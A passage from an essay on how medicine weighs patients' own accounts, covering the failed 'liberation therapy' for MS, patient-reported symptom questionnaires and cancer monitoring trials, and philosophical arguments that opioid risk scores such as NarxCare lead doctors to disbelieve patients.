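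Pullman, Zarzeczny and Picard (2013), in *Media, politics and science policy*, describe the response in Canada, where Picard, a health journalist, had helped to break the story. On 21 November 2009 the CTV network broadcast a half-hour documentary that showed patients before and after the surgery, with their symptoms apparently relieved. Four days later, an online petition supporting the procedure had 17,624 signatures. Picard's newspaper had warned people with MS not to rush off for surgery, but bloggers left out the warnings and testimonials accumulated. By April 2011 there were more than 500 Facebook pages, groups or events about the theory, according to *Social media can alter research priorities, study says* (2011). The procedure's name may have helped because, as *Caught in a no-win situation*, a study of conversations between patients and neurologists, points out, "liberation" can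 suggest freedom from the disease as well as from a blocked vein.

Patients with MS paid clinics in Poland, Costa Rica and Bulgaria for the procedure, and many were willing to spend their life savings. There is no reason to think they were dishonest, and they weren't obviously foolish either, since MS drugs were often disappointing. A study of these patients takes its title from something one of them said, *I knew what was going to happen if I did nothing*.

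Many did feel better afterwards. British Columbia set up a registry of people who had had the procedure, and interviewers phoned them several times. Of the 83 people they followed for a year, 61% reported less fatigue at the first interview, but few of the improvements lasted. Across all the procedures in the registry, 74% of patients had needed a cane, walker or wheelchair beforehand and 72% needed one afterwards. Pullman and colleagues report dangerous blood clots in patients elsewhere and the death of a 35-year-old Canadian, Mahir Mostic, in 2010.

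Politicians were under pressure to pay for research. Chafe (2011) reports in *The rise of people power* that an expert panel had concluded that a trial of the procedure was not justified without "clear and convincing evidence" for the theory. Saskatchewan promised $5 million for trials anyway. When its own research foundation judged that none of the proposals deserved funding, the province paid for residents to join a trial in Albany, New York, and 682 people applied for an expected 86 places. A federal panel backed a small early trial in June 2011, although the evidence was still inconclusive. Pullman, who sat on that panel, thinks political pressure influenced it.

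Researchers first undermined the theory that narrowed veins cause MS. *Study finds narrowing of veins is not unique to people with MS* (2013), from the Vancouver research institute VCHRI, reports high rates of narrowed veins in the general population and no association with MS. The treatment might still have helped in some other way, and two larger sham-controlled trials tested whether it did.

Zamboni led one of the trials himself. Zamboni, Tesio and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and Safety of Extracranial Vein Angioplasty in Multiple Sclerosis*, randomly assigned 115 people with relapsing-remitting MS, 76 to vein opening and 39 to a sham. Everyone had a catheter threaded into the neck veins. For the sham, the surgeon made the catheter speed up suddenly inside the vein, and the radiologist made a remark implying that the balloon had worked. A year later, assessors who didn't know which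 procedure each patient had undergone tested walking, balance, hand skills, eyesight and bladder emptying. In the vein-opening group, 41% had improved, compared with 49% in the sham group. The treated patients had somewhat fewer new brain lesions, an average of 1.40 against 1.95, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The trial fell short of its target of 423 patients, partly because many people had already paid for the procedure at private clinics and others didn't want to risk a sham. The result rules out the 15-point advantage in function that the researchers had hoped for, but not a useful effect on lesions. The balloon also failed to restore blood flow in nearly half of the treated patients. Zamboni and colleagues still concluded that doctors cannot recommend the procedure for MS, though they left open the possibility that a subgroup might benefit.

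The other trial, in Canada, cost $5.4 million according to the UBC Faculty of Medicine, whose neurologist Anthony Traboulsee led it. Of the 104 participants, 49 had their veins opened. The main measure of benefit was a quality-of-life questionnaire that patients filled in themselves. After 48 weeks, the average score for physical health had risen by 1.4 points in the vein-opening group and 1.3 in the sham group. Brain scans showed no benefit either, according to the MS Society of Canada's *MS Society-funded clinical trial confirms venoplasty for treatment of MS is ineffective*. Although the questionnaire collected structured self-reports rather than stories, the trial did take into account how patients felt.

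Figures from Zamboni's trial allow a rough estimate of how much evidence one testimonial provides. About 49% of his sham patients improved, and about 64% of the treated patients would have improved if vein opening had worked as well as he hoped. A treated patient's improvement is therefore about 1.3 times as likely if the treatment works as if it does nothing (0.64 divided by 0.49). Someone who starts at 50% confidence in the treatment should move to about 57% after hearing one such story. This assumes we would also have heard from the patient if nothing had changed. When only the people who improved speak up, we hear a story of improvement whether or not the treatment works, so the ratio falls to about 1 and even a hundred such stories provide almost no evidence.

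Supporters of the therapy often pointed out that doctors had once treated the discoverers of the bacterium behind stomach ulcers as quacks. This story has the same weakness as a patient's testimonial, because few people retell the stories of researchers who were called quacks and turned out to be wrong.

Long COVID patients also organised through social media, against official doubt, and they were right. But they were mainly reporting something they could observe, such as "I am still ill after seven weeks." The liberation patients may well have been right that they got better, but "The operation made me better" also makes a claim about cause, which a patient can't observe.

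In one sense the campaign worked the way defenders of evidence hierarchies would want, because patients' stories raised a hypothesis and researchers tested it. This process took about eight years and more than $20 million in Canada and the United States. Benjaminy, Schepmyer and colleagues (2018), in *Resilience, trust, and civic engagement in the post-CCSVI era*, interviewed 20 Canadians with MS who had not had the procedure. The interviewees criticized the spending, and one called it "just wasted money" that could have gone to stem cell research. Their criticism shows that the most visible patients don't necessarily speak for the others.

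Claims of benefit continued after Zamboni's trial. Beggs, Giaquinta and colleagues (2018), in *Mid-term sustained relief from headaches after balloon angioplasty*, reported that headaches improved in MS patients who had their neck veins widened. The procedure could relieve headaches even if it doesn't treat MS, but without a sham group nobody can tell whether it did.

### The reply from inside evidence-based medicine

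The MS story does not require a doctor to ignore the individual patient. Sackett and colleagues included patients' preferences in their definition of evidence-based medicine from the start, and the hierarchy of evidence exists to judge studies of what treatments do.

Greenhalgh and colleagues, who are patients and carers as well as academics, call distrust of anecdotes "entirely appropriate" when doctors are deciding whether to rely on what happened to some other patient. They think it misplaced, and even harmful, when applied to what doctors know about the patient they are treating. Their example is a person who has taken a statin, a cholesterol drug, thousands of times without muscle pain. This person's chance of getting muscle pain from it tomorrow is much lower than the published average.

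The hierarchy also gives less support to AI tools than it might appear to. A model trained on health records learns from observational data, which rank below randomised trials on questions of treatment. Patients on a certain drug may have done better in the records only because doctors gave it to healthier people. A tool that recommends the drug on that basis repeats, in a more sophisticated form, the testimonial's mistake of crediting a treatment for an improvement that may have another cause.

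Greenhalgh and colleagues list six "biases" in evidence-based medicine, which they blame on its methods, not its practitioners. Most of these apply, to varying degrees, to AI tools that learn from records.

Patients have had little say in most published research. In a large trial of type 1 diabetes that began in 1983, intensive treatment reduced damage to small blood vessels but tripled the rate of severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The researchers judged the benefit worth the risk, and no patients had helped to design or oversee the trial. The builders of an AI tool make a similar judgement when they choose the outcome it is trained on. A diabetes tool trained only to prevent eye and kidney damage would push people towards tight control even if they feared passing out while driving, and training it on more data wouldn't change that.

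Power imbalances in the consulting room can silence patients. The doctor decides whether a patient's account is important and credible enough to write down, and some people with diabetes learned to hide their own treatment decisions so that professionals wouldn't become "patronizing or angry". This probably matters more for AI than for trials, because trial staff ask everyone the same questions, while a model trained on records learns from whatever the doctor chose to write. If patients hide their decisions, the record will also be wrong about which treatment they followed.

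Evidence-based medicine mostly studies people who seek care and manage to get it, and health records mostly cover the same people. A sick person who can't get an appointment has no recorded symptoms or diagnosis, so a model trained on those records will treat that person as a healthy example.

Clinical records are also biased towards the consultation, although people with long-term conditions make most of their decisions at home, with help from family, friends and other patients. The records contain little about any of this. That gap is a serious problem for a tool that advises people on managing their illness from day to day, but a minor one for a tool that reads scans.

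The hierarchy's low ranking of personal experience applies only in part to medical AI. Patients on a common type of antidepressant complained for years of an "electric head feeling", and nobody took much notice because it fitted none of the formal categories of side effect. A tool with a fixed list of inputs would make the same mistake. But the liberation therapy case gives designers good reason to keep the hierarchy's caution about stories that credit a treatment with a recovery.

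The remaining bias is a tendency to mistake the use of decision aids for patient-centred care. Better training data would not remove it, because it concerns what clinicians do with a tool. Greenhalgh and colleagues note that people make many choices for reasons other than effectiveness, such as family plans or the memory of an ancestor. A more accurate percentage may not help a patient who chooses for such reasons much.

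## The case for turning patients' accounts into measurements

The researchers in the Canadian trial of liberation therapy relied on patients' own reports of how they felt, but they asked everyone the same questions at the same times, including the patients who had the sham procedure. Specialists in health measurement think medicine should generally treat patients' accounts this way. They accept that patients are the best judges of their own pain or tiredness, but they consider an ordinary account weak evidence because nobody can compare it with other accounts or say how much error it contains.

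Advocates of measurement also distrust the usual alternative, a clinician's version of what the patient said. *Validity and Reliability of the U.S. National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes Version* (Dueck, Mendoza and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that staff running cancer trials may miss up to half of the side effects patients can feel. No blood test measures nausea, so researchers must rely on either the patient's answer or someone else's record of it.

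### Making and testing a questionnaire

Dueck and colleagues were testing the PRO-CTCAE, a bank of questions the US National Cancer Institute developed for cancer trials. Trial staff were already grading side effects against a standard list of 790 adverse events. The developers picked 78 that patients could report themselves, such as vomiting and hair loss, and wrote one to three questions about each, 124 in all. Each trial uses only the questions that suit its treatment.

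The wording follows templates, such as "What was the SEVERITY of your __________ at its WORST?" The patient thinks back over the past seven days and chooses none, mild, moderate, severe or very severe. Other questions ask how often a symptom occurred or how much it interfered with daily activities. The seven-day period is a compromise. According to *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period*, patients remember more over one week than over two or three, but some studies need daily reports.

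Researchers then interview patients to check whether they understand the questions as intended. For the PRO-CTCAE, they interviewed 127 people in three rounds. Of 80 symptom terms, 63 caused no difficulty, and the researchers reworded the other 17 until the difficulties stopped. Translations need the same check. In *Japanese translation and linguistic validation*, 33 questions were hard to understand and 65 were hard to answer for at least one of 21 patients. On closer examination, though, no more than 24 of the patients' remarks showed real trouble understanding the questions.

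The next test is validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to. Nobody can observe a patient's fatigue directly, so researchers look for the patterns they would expect if the question worked. Dueck and colleagues gave the questions to 940 patients at nine US cancer centres and practices, along with an established quality-of-life questionnaire. Answers about the severity of memory problems correlated at 0.69 with that questionnaire's score for mental functioning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Severity of breathlessness correlated at 0.47 with physical functioning. The researchers also expected higher symptom scores from patients whose clinicians rated them as more limited by illness. They found this for 94 of the 124 questions, but only 58 showed a difference too large to attribute to chance.

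The researchers counted 119 questions as validated, but their criteria were lenient. A question needed only one statistically significant result among several comparisons, and a correlation of 0.1 was enough. At 0.1, one score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Most questions had stronger correlations, but the validated questions still vary widely in quality.

Reliability means getting much the same answer when nothing has changed. Eighty patients answered 49 of the questions again about one working day later, and the researchers calculated:

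reliability = variation between patients / (variation between patients + variation within the same patient)

The median reliability was 0.76, and 13 of the 49 questions fell below 0.7, the usual minimum. A reliability of 0.76 is good enough for comparing large groups, but less so for a single patient. Suppose the answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point across patients. The difference between two answers from a patient whose symptom hasn't changed will then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.24), or about 0.7 points. A one-point move from "mild" to "moderate" may well be measurement error.

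Researchers also check responsiveness, which is whether scores change when patients say their condition has changed. Dueck and colleagues found that scores did change for 23 of the 27 questions they checked, but not by much.

The last step is to decide how big a change has to be before it matters. A large enough trial can detect an improvement that no patient would notice, so researchers set a threshold, the minimal clinically important difference. A common method is to find patients who say they feel "a little better" and see how far their scores moved. In *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned German women to usual care or to weekly questionnaires, with a phone call from a nurse or doctor if their answers got worse. On a scale where the general population averages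 50, the monitored women scored 5.4 points lower for fatigue after six months than the women in usual care, which was above the threshold of 3.3. Their quality of life was 0.8 points higher, below its threshold of 2.9.

Thresholds vary, though. Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, used a threshold of 5 points, so they counted a 3.9-point improvement in fatigue as too small to matter. That improvement would have met the threshold in the trial by Karsten and colleagues. The two trials used different questionnaires and enrolled patients at different stages of cancer, so their thresholds needn't agree, but anyone reading that a treatment made a "meaningful" difference should ask where the threshold came from.

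### Two trials of symptom reporting in cancer care

If patients' answers are good evidence, patients should do better when clinicians act on them. The American oncologist Ethan Basch led two randomised trials that tested this using structured self-reports rather than stories.

The first trial took place at one specialist hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and enrolled 766 people starting chemotherapy for cancer that had spread. Some answered online questions about 12 common symptoms, at and between visits. Nurses received email alerts about severe or worsening symptoms, and oncologists received a report at each visit. The other patients had usual care, discussing symptoms at appointments and phoning if they were worried. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017), in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, found that half of the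 patients who reported symptoms online survived at least 31.2 months, against 26.0 months with usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time the death rate was about 17% lower in the reporting group.

Five extra months would be a good result for a cancer drug. *Remote Oncology Care*, a review, describes a small French trial that also found longer survival. Denis and colleagues followed 133 people with lung cancer, and median survival was 22.5 months with weekly questionnaires and 14.9 months without.

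Basch's second trial, PRO-TECT, was larger and closer to ordinary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 community cancer practices to symptom reporting or usual care, and enrolled 1,191 people with metastatic cancer. Patients at the reporting practices answered a weekly survey about nine PRO-CTCAE symptoms, falls and general functioning, online or by automated phone call, for up to a year. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, found no difference in survival, with a hazard ratio of 0.99. According to Oncology Nursing News' *PRO-TECT Trial Shows That ePROs May Be Feasibly Implemented Into Routine Oncology*, 42.0% of the reporting group and 43.5% of the usual-care group were alive after two years.

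Other outcomes did improve:

| Outcome in PRO-TECT | Symptom reporting | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until physical function got worse | 12.6 months | 8.5 months |
| Median time until symptoms got worse | 12.7 months | 9.9 months |
| Median time until quality of life got worse | 15.6 months | 12.2 months |
| Average emergency visits per patient in 12 months | 1.02 | 1.30 |

Patients in the reporting group also went longer before their first emergency visit (hazard ratio 0.84). Basch and colleagues report "a 6.1% reduction in the cumulative incidence of emergency visits", where cumulative incidence is the share of patients who have had at least one visit by a certain time. UNC Lineberger's press release, *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, changed this to a 6.1% reduction in emergency visits, but the number of visits per patient fell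 by about 22%, from 1.30 to 1.02.

The 6.1% is almost certainly an absolute fall, in percentage points. If half of the usual-care patients had an emergency visit within the year, a hazard ratio of 0.84 would lower that share to about 44%, a drop of roughly 6 points. For 6.1% to be a relative fall, about 86% of usual-care patients would have had to make a visit, which is unlikely given an average of 1.30 visits each, since some patients go many times. With an absolute fall of 6.1 points, about 16 patients have to report their symptoms for a year for one of them to avoid going to an emergency department.

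### Why only one trial found longer survival

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The range of hazard ratios compatible with the data (the 95% confidence interval) was 0.70 to 0.99 in the first trial and 0.83 to 1.17 in PRO-TECT. If symptom reporting had exactly the same effect on survival in both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. An average of the two, weighted by precision, gives a hazard ratio of about 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.02. A modest survival benefit is still possible, but the first trial's 17% reduction in the death rate looks optimistic.

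The first trial was also designed to measure quality of life, and Basch and colleagues decided to look at survival later, though before they analysed the data. Striking results from unplanned analyses often shrink when a larger trial tests them.

There may be real differences as well. Nurses in the first trial responded to 77% of alerts with a specific action, such as advice over the phone, a drug for the symptom or a change in chemotherapy dose. Nurses at the PRO-TECT practices had less time. *Abstract 2030O*, the trial's conference abstract, suggests that the pandemic and nursing shortages may have weakened the effect. The Hospitalist reports that about a quarter of the nurses were reluctant to go on using the system, partly because of the calls that alerts required. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because patients who enrolled before March 2019 had finished their year of surveys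 by the time it reached the United States. In the first trial, patients who reported symptoms stayed on chemotherapy 1.9 months longer on average, which may have prolonged their lives. Newer cancer drugs may since have reduced the benefit of longer chemotherapy.

Unlike the liberation therapy trials, neither of these trials used a sham treatment, so a placebo response may have improved patients' ratings of their function, symptoms and quality of life. This matters less for emergency visits, which the researchers counted from medical charts, so the fall in visits is probably PRO-TECT's most convincing result.

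It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the information and how much from the phone calls. The trial by Deutsch and colleagues comes closest to separating them. All the patients had early breast cancer, got an app with advice and filled in questionnaires at six fixed points, but only half also had weekly screening with alerts to the care team. The screening and alerts brought small improvements in fatigue, anxiety and social life, all below the researchers' threshold. Deutsch and colleagues argue that the benefit of symptom reporting depends less on collecting the data than on what happens after a patient reports a symptom.

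### Rating what patients say in interviews

A second way to make patients' accounts more systematic keeps their words for longer. Researchers interview patients, analyse the transcripts for common themes, and publish a qualitative study. Other researchers then pool several such studies and rate how much confidence each pooled finding deserves. They usually do the rating with GRADE-CERQual, a method from the GRADE Working Group, a network that develops ways of rating evidence for guidelines.

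*Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* defines confidence as how far a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Reviewers consider flaws in how the studies were done, how well the finding fits the data behind it, whether there is enough data, and how relevant the studies are to the question. In *Women's views and experiences of augmentation of labour with synthetic oxytocin infusion*, a plan for a review of this kind, each finding starts at high confidence, and two reviewers working separately lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns.

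*Retention in trials* applies the method to people's reasons for dropping out of clinical trials. One finding, drawn from five studies, was that some people stopped because their health changed. For example, some who felt better saw no point in filling in a follow-up questionnaire. The reviewers rated their confidence in this finding as moderate, mainly because they had limited data. The finding is awkward for people who prefer questionnaires, because the missing answers may come from patients who are doing well, and scores can't show why those patients stopped answering.

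The World Health Organization used GRADE-CERQual ratings in its 2016 guideline on antenatal care. The guideline recommends at least eight contacts with health services during pregnancy, up from four in the previous model. Much of the reason for the increase was evidence about deaths around the time of birth. The panel used pooled studies of women's views to judge what women valued in antenatal care and whether they would find each recommendation acceptable. This division of labour is sensible because it separates the question of whether a treatment works from the question of what matters to patients.

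A doctor can't tell from a rating of high confidence how many patients share a view, or whether a particular patient does. Designers can use the rating to help decide what a decision-support tool should ask about, but not as the tool's input about an individual patient.

### What a story loses when it becomes a score

If the woman on the stairs had been having chemotherapy and had filled in the PRO-CTCAE that Friday, she might have rated her shortness of breath as "severe" and its interference with her daily activities as "quite a bit". The other woman, who has been slightly breathless at the top of the third flight for ten years, would probably have chosen "mild" and "not at all". The questionnaire is a clear improvement on the risk score in the earlier example, which gave both women a 1.

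But it would not record that her trouble began on Tuesday, because it covers the past seven days as a whole. It would also leave out the cloth, the stairs, the husband she looks after, and the long flight on Monday, which pointed to a blood clot.

Scholars in the medical humanities would say that this is bound to happen, because a questionnaire collects answers only to the questions its makers thought to ask. The PRO-CTCAE is open to this objection because its symptoms came from a list that clinicians were already using. *Obtaining Patient-Reported Outcome Data via a Home Patient Monitoring App* adds that patients or their carers could detect many more side effects on that list than the questionnaire includes.

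The usual reply, that patients can help write the questions, answers part of the objection. People who had never had long COVID would have struggled to write the symptom list that patients created for their own survey. Patients who help with a breathlessness questionnaire might well add a question about stairs. But they would be unlikely to add one about flights, and if they did, another patient would report something nobody had foreseen.

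Some questionnaire designers have left room for such facts. In *Feasibility and acceptability of electronic symptom surveillance with clinician feedback*, a Danish study of men with prostate cancer, patients could write in any symptom that the 41 questions missed. A French hospital programme described in *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* lets patients send an "I don't feel good" alert at any time. Both seem like good ideas, but they are also a concession to the humanities scholars' argument. A write-in answer is a short free narrative with no score or known reliability, and it is useful only if a nurse, or perhaps a language model, reads it.

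### What a score gives a decision-support tool

A tool can use a score as soon as the patient enters it. Deutsch and colleagues' system asked patients each week to rate their health from 0 to 100. A rating below 50, or a drop of 10 points or more, led to further questions about symptoms, and the care team had to contact patients within 24 hours of the most serious answers. A rule like this could not be applied directly to "it feels like breathing through cloth", because someone would first have to decide how bad that was.

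A questionnaire also makes it clear what a 0 means. In GP records, a 0 for breathlessness may mean only that nobody wrote anything down, but when a patient answers "none" on a questionnaire, we know that somebody asked. If a patient doesn't answer, the tool can record the gap and staff can follow up. PRO-TECT practices phoned patients who had missed a survey, which is probably one reason they collected 91.5% of the weekly surveys they expected.

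Because every patient answers the same question, a tool's builders can estimate how much weight to give each answer. Because they know how reliable the question is, they can estimate how often an alert will be a false alarm. Patients' scores can also serve as training labels, as they did for a model that learned from X-rays to predict how much knee pain patients reported.

Alerts still take staff time. In the trial by Karsten and colleagues, patients' answers set off 3,019 alerts, and nearly half of the resulting calls needed no further action. The researchers also had to revise the alert rules partway through. Patients' scores can also be hard to match to treatment guidelines. *Obtaining Patient-Reported Outcome Data via a Home Patient Monitoring App* reports that guidelines for managing side effects use clinicians' grades, and that some PRO-CTCAE answers are hard to convert into them.

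Sometimes the answers don't come from the patient. Oncology News' *Digital symptom monitoring with nurse support helps maintain quality of life* reports on a trial of 1,214 people with advanced cancer in Hong Kong, in which carers made up 67.6% of the app's users. A carer may notice things that an exhausted patient doesn't mention, but can only guess how bad the pain is. A tool that records a symptom as "severe" should therefore also record whether the patient or a carer described it that way.

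## The case that AI can make patients less believed

Nurses in the symptom-reporting trials had little reason to doubt patients' answers, since few people gain anything by inventing nausea. Doctors who prescribe opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction, have more reason for doubt, because nobody can see pain and some patients do lie to get the drugs. Many American doctors can now check a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to prescribe, and several philosophers argue that such scores lead doctors to believe patients less than they should.

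These philosophers build on Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which describes two ways people are wronged as knowers. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people struggle to make sense of their own experience because society has kept people like them from helping to form the concepts they need. One of Fricker's examples is postpartum depression. Before doctors recognised it, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers and had no better explanation. People with long COVID in the spring of 2020 were in a similar position, though part of that gap came from the newness of the virus, which was bad luck rather than injustice.

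Kidd and Carel argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016) that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to both forms of epistemic injustice. Stereotypes portray ill people as confused, as too anxious to think straight, or as "the moaner" and "the drama queen". Short appointments, shift work and standard protocols give patients few chances to prove these stereotypes wrong, and some eventually stop trying. The circumstances of an appointment can also silence people. Kidd and Carel quote a woman who sat in a hospital gown that wouldn't close while her consultant explained that she needed an operation. She took in almost nothing and didn't reply.

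Kidd and Carel accept that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries can make a person's account untrustworthy, and that many patients understand parts of their illness less well than their doctors do. But they claim that doctors' judgements of credibility are "too often prejudicial". This is partly a claim about frequency, and the evidence for it is thin. They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits, in which only 17 patients got to finish their opening statement and the first interruption came after an average of 18 seconds. Doctors were clearly losing information, but a doctor with a full waiting room may interrupt everyone, including patients whose word he trusts completely.

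### The NarxCare score

American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that track who receives opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Appriss (now Bamboo Health), is the dominant software for turning this data into risk scores, which are meant to show how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) takes a list of NarxCare's inputs from the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva. The list includes how far the patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers and specialists the patient has seen, how the patient pays, any criminal record, and any history of sexual abuse or similar trauma. Outsiders can't fully check the list because the company does not publish its data sources or the weight it gives each input.

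Most of these inputs can have an innocent explanation. People in rural areas travel far to a pharmacy, and people with complicated illnesses see many specialists. Some inputs also raise the scores of whole groups. Women report sexual abuse more often than men, and American police watch racial minorities more closely, which makes them more likely to have a criminal record.

Pozzi's main example is a young woman called Kathryn, whose story first appeared in *Wired*. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes severe abdominal pain that opioid tablets mostly controlled. In July 2020 she went to hospital in pain. Staff gave her opioids but discharged her a few days later, while she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient because of her scores, and pharmacies refused to serve her. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs. She worked out that the scores probably came from strong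 medicines for her sick pets, presumably recorded under her name, but she still couldn't clear her record.

Pozzi's two papers on the case differ on what the hospital told the patient. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) reports that someone there said she probably wasn't aware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". In the other paper, the hospital discharged her without any explanation. The difference matters because a patient who is told about a score at least has a chance to respond to it.

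### Pozzi's argument

When an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor doesn't need to wonder whether the patient is honest about the pain. Chronic pain often has no visible sign, so the doctor has to judge whether the patient is trustworthy. Fricker calls the clues people use to make this judgment "markers of trustworthiness." Being a gentleman was one of these markers in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that doctors now use the risk score as such a marker and find it persuasive because it looks objective.

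A doctor who reads the score this way trusts the patient less overall, and may also doubt what she says about things the score doesn't measure, such as how much pain she is in.

She then has no good way to win that credibility back. Neither she nor her doctor can see how the software arrived at the score, and neither can enter a correction. A doctor who ignores a high score risks being labelled an overprescriber and losing their licence. In ordinary practice, a second doctor might notice and correct the first one's prejudice, but every doctor who looks up this patient sees the same score. Pozzi describes the result as a "contestability vacuum". (Disparaging words in a patient's notes can travel in much the same way, and a language model that trusts clinical documents over patients may pass them on.)

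Pozzi accepts that doctors may act on valid reasons to distrust what a patient says. The injustice lies in distrusting patients for invalid reasons.

The claim that doctors do treat the scores as markers has the weakest evidence. Pozzi cites interviews in which one clinician described keeping the database report secret from patients and called it "a cat and mouse thing". Another would leave the room, look up the report and confront patients who seemed to be lying. In a separate study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records, except for acute conditions they could verify. These clinicians clearly trusted the database over the patient. But the quotations are about reports, and a report that lists last week's prescription is good evidence against someone who denies having had one. Doctors may plausibly extend the same trust to a computed score, but these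 interviews don't show it.

Pozzi also objects to drawing conclusions about one person from a pattern in a population without considering that person's situation. Taken strictly, this objection would count against most risk scores, including the British cancer score that helps GPs decide whom to refer. Opioid scores seem to differ in what happens after an error. A patient with a falsely high cancer score goes for tests, which will usually clear her, but one with a falsely high opioid score may lose her doctor, and no test can prove that she isn't going to misuse a drug.

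### Which patients get a wrong score

Hummel's *Privilege Under Review* (2026) gathers the evidence on NarxCare's accuracy. Clinicians who reviewed the software concluded that there is too little evidence to support its wide use, and other researchers have called for independent validation. Oliva argues that NarxCare gives inflated scores to marginalised patients.

A 2021 study by Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared one part of NarxCare, a measure of overdose risk, with the ASSIST, a World Health Organization screening questionnaire about alcohol, tobacco and drug use. Patients who scored high on the NarxCare measure but showed no sign of risky use on the questionnaire were more likely than others to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. The measure therefore seems to have overstated the risk for people with a strong need for pain relief.

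The ASSIST is a structured self-report, so by treating it as the standard, Cochran and colleagues trusted what patients said about themselves. Some patients may have hidden their drug use, but that would not easily explain why the mismatches were concentrated among the sickest people.

Overdose is also different from misuse. Someone who is very ill and takes a high dose exactly as prescribed may be in real danger of an overdose, so some of the scores that look wrong when compared with the questionnaire may have been right about overdose. A doctor who sees such a score has a reason to adjust the dose and watch the patient closely, but no reason to think the patient is lying. If doctors read overdose risk as a sign of dishonesty, they are making the mistake Pozzi describes, and a more accurate overdose score wouldn't prevent it.

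### When disbelief is deserved

Hummel, a philosopher at the University of Lucerne, thinks critics of medical AI too often presume injustice when they should demonstrate it. On Fricker's definition, a patient suffers testimonial injustice only if she received less credibility than she deserved and prejudice was the reason. Both conditions need evidence. Hummel thinks such injustice is likely in medicine, where prejudices about race and sex exist as they do elsewhere, but points out that researchers have done little to establish how often it happens or by what mechanism.

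Hummel borrows an example from the philosopher Morten Byskov to show that low credibility can be deserved. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but most know nothing about flying, so a pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice on it. The example works for advice about flying, but a passenger who sees smoke coming from under a seat has useful information for the crew, and patients are often in that passenger's position.

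The next objection concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other information that should count. Hummel notes that researchers have studied this bias in clinicians more thoroughly than they have studied prejudice. Prejudice, in Fricker's sense, is an attitude towards a type of person that resists contrary evidence and usually involves some emotional investment. A doctor who trusts the computer over every patient, and over colleagues too, makes an error that needn't involve this attitude.

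Whether doctors disbelieve patients out of prejudice or because they overrate software matters because the remedies differ. Teaching doctors about stereotypes will do little for those who overrate software, while showing them how often the score is wrong might help. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could give doctors the same patient's account with a high score, a low score or no score, vary the patient's race or sex, and ask how far they believed the account. If a high score lowered belief equally for every patient, automation bias would be the likely explanation. If it lowered belief more for Black patients, prejudice would probably be a cause as well.

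Pozzi's reply doesn't depend on any doctor's attitude. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that institutions can shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so", and Pozzi counts NarxCare as an example. Hummel answers that claims of institutional injustice need evidence too.

Hummel concludes that NarxCare causes epistemic injustice. Clinicians in effect have to use the software, its scores are unreliable, and its errors seem to fall unevenly. What patients and doctors know is clearly relevant when the score is this poor, yet the score overrides it. This conclusion fits awkwardly with the earlier demand for proof of prejudice, since none of this evidence shows that anyone was prejudiced. It makes more sense under something like Anderson's institutional account. Hummel and Pozzi agree about Kathryn for different reasons. Pozzi rejects any use of machine learning to pick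 out likely drug misusers, whereas Hummel rejects this score because it is unreliable.

### A score accurate enough to overrule the patient

Suppose a company built a very good score and a doctor let it override patients. Hummel sees two ways to describe this. Perhaps there would be no injustice, because patients would have no relevant knowledge to add on that one question. Or there would be some injustice, which people would have to weigh against the benefits of better care.

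A hypothetical example shows how much a patient's own account could still add to a risk score. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients who ask for opioids misuse them. An ordinary score flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 others, so a flagged patient has a 47% chance of misusing opioids (80 out of 170). A very good score flags 95 of the 100 and only 9 of the others, which raises the chance to 91% (95 out of 104).

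A flagged patient might say, "I don't misuse opioids." If everyone who doesn't misuse them says this, and so do 90% of those who do, the denial lowers the chance of misuse from 47% to 44% with the ordinary score, and from 91% to 90% with the very good one. A bare denial is weak evidence with either score because nearly everybody would make it, so a doctor who gives it little weight does the patient no injustice.

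Kathryn could do more than deny misuse. She could say that her pets' medicines might explain the score, and one call to the vet would have confirmed the prescriptions. Suppose that 5 of the 9 people the very good score wrongly flags can give an explanation that checks out, compared with 2 of the 95 misusers it flags. The chance that a flagged patient with such an explanation is a misuser is then 29% (2 out of 7), down from 91% for all flagged patients. The pets' prescriptions are the same kind of fact as the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

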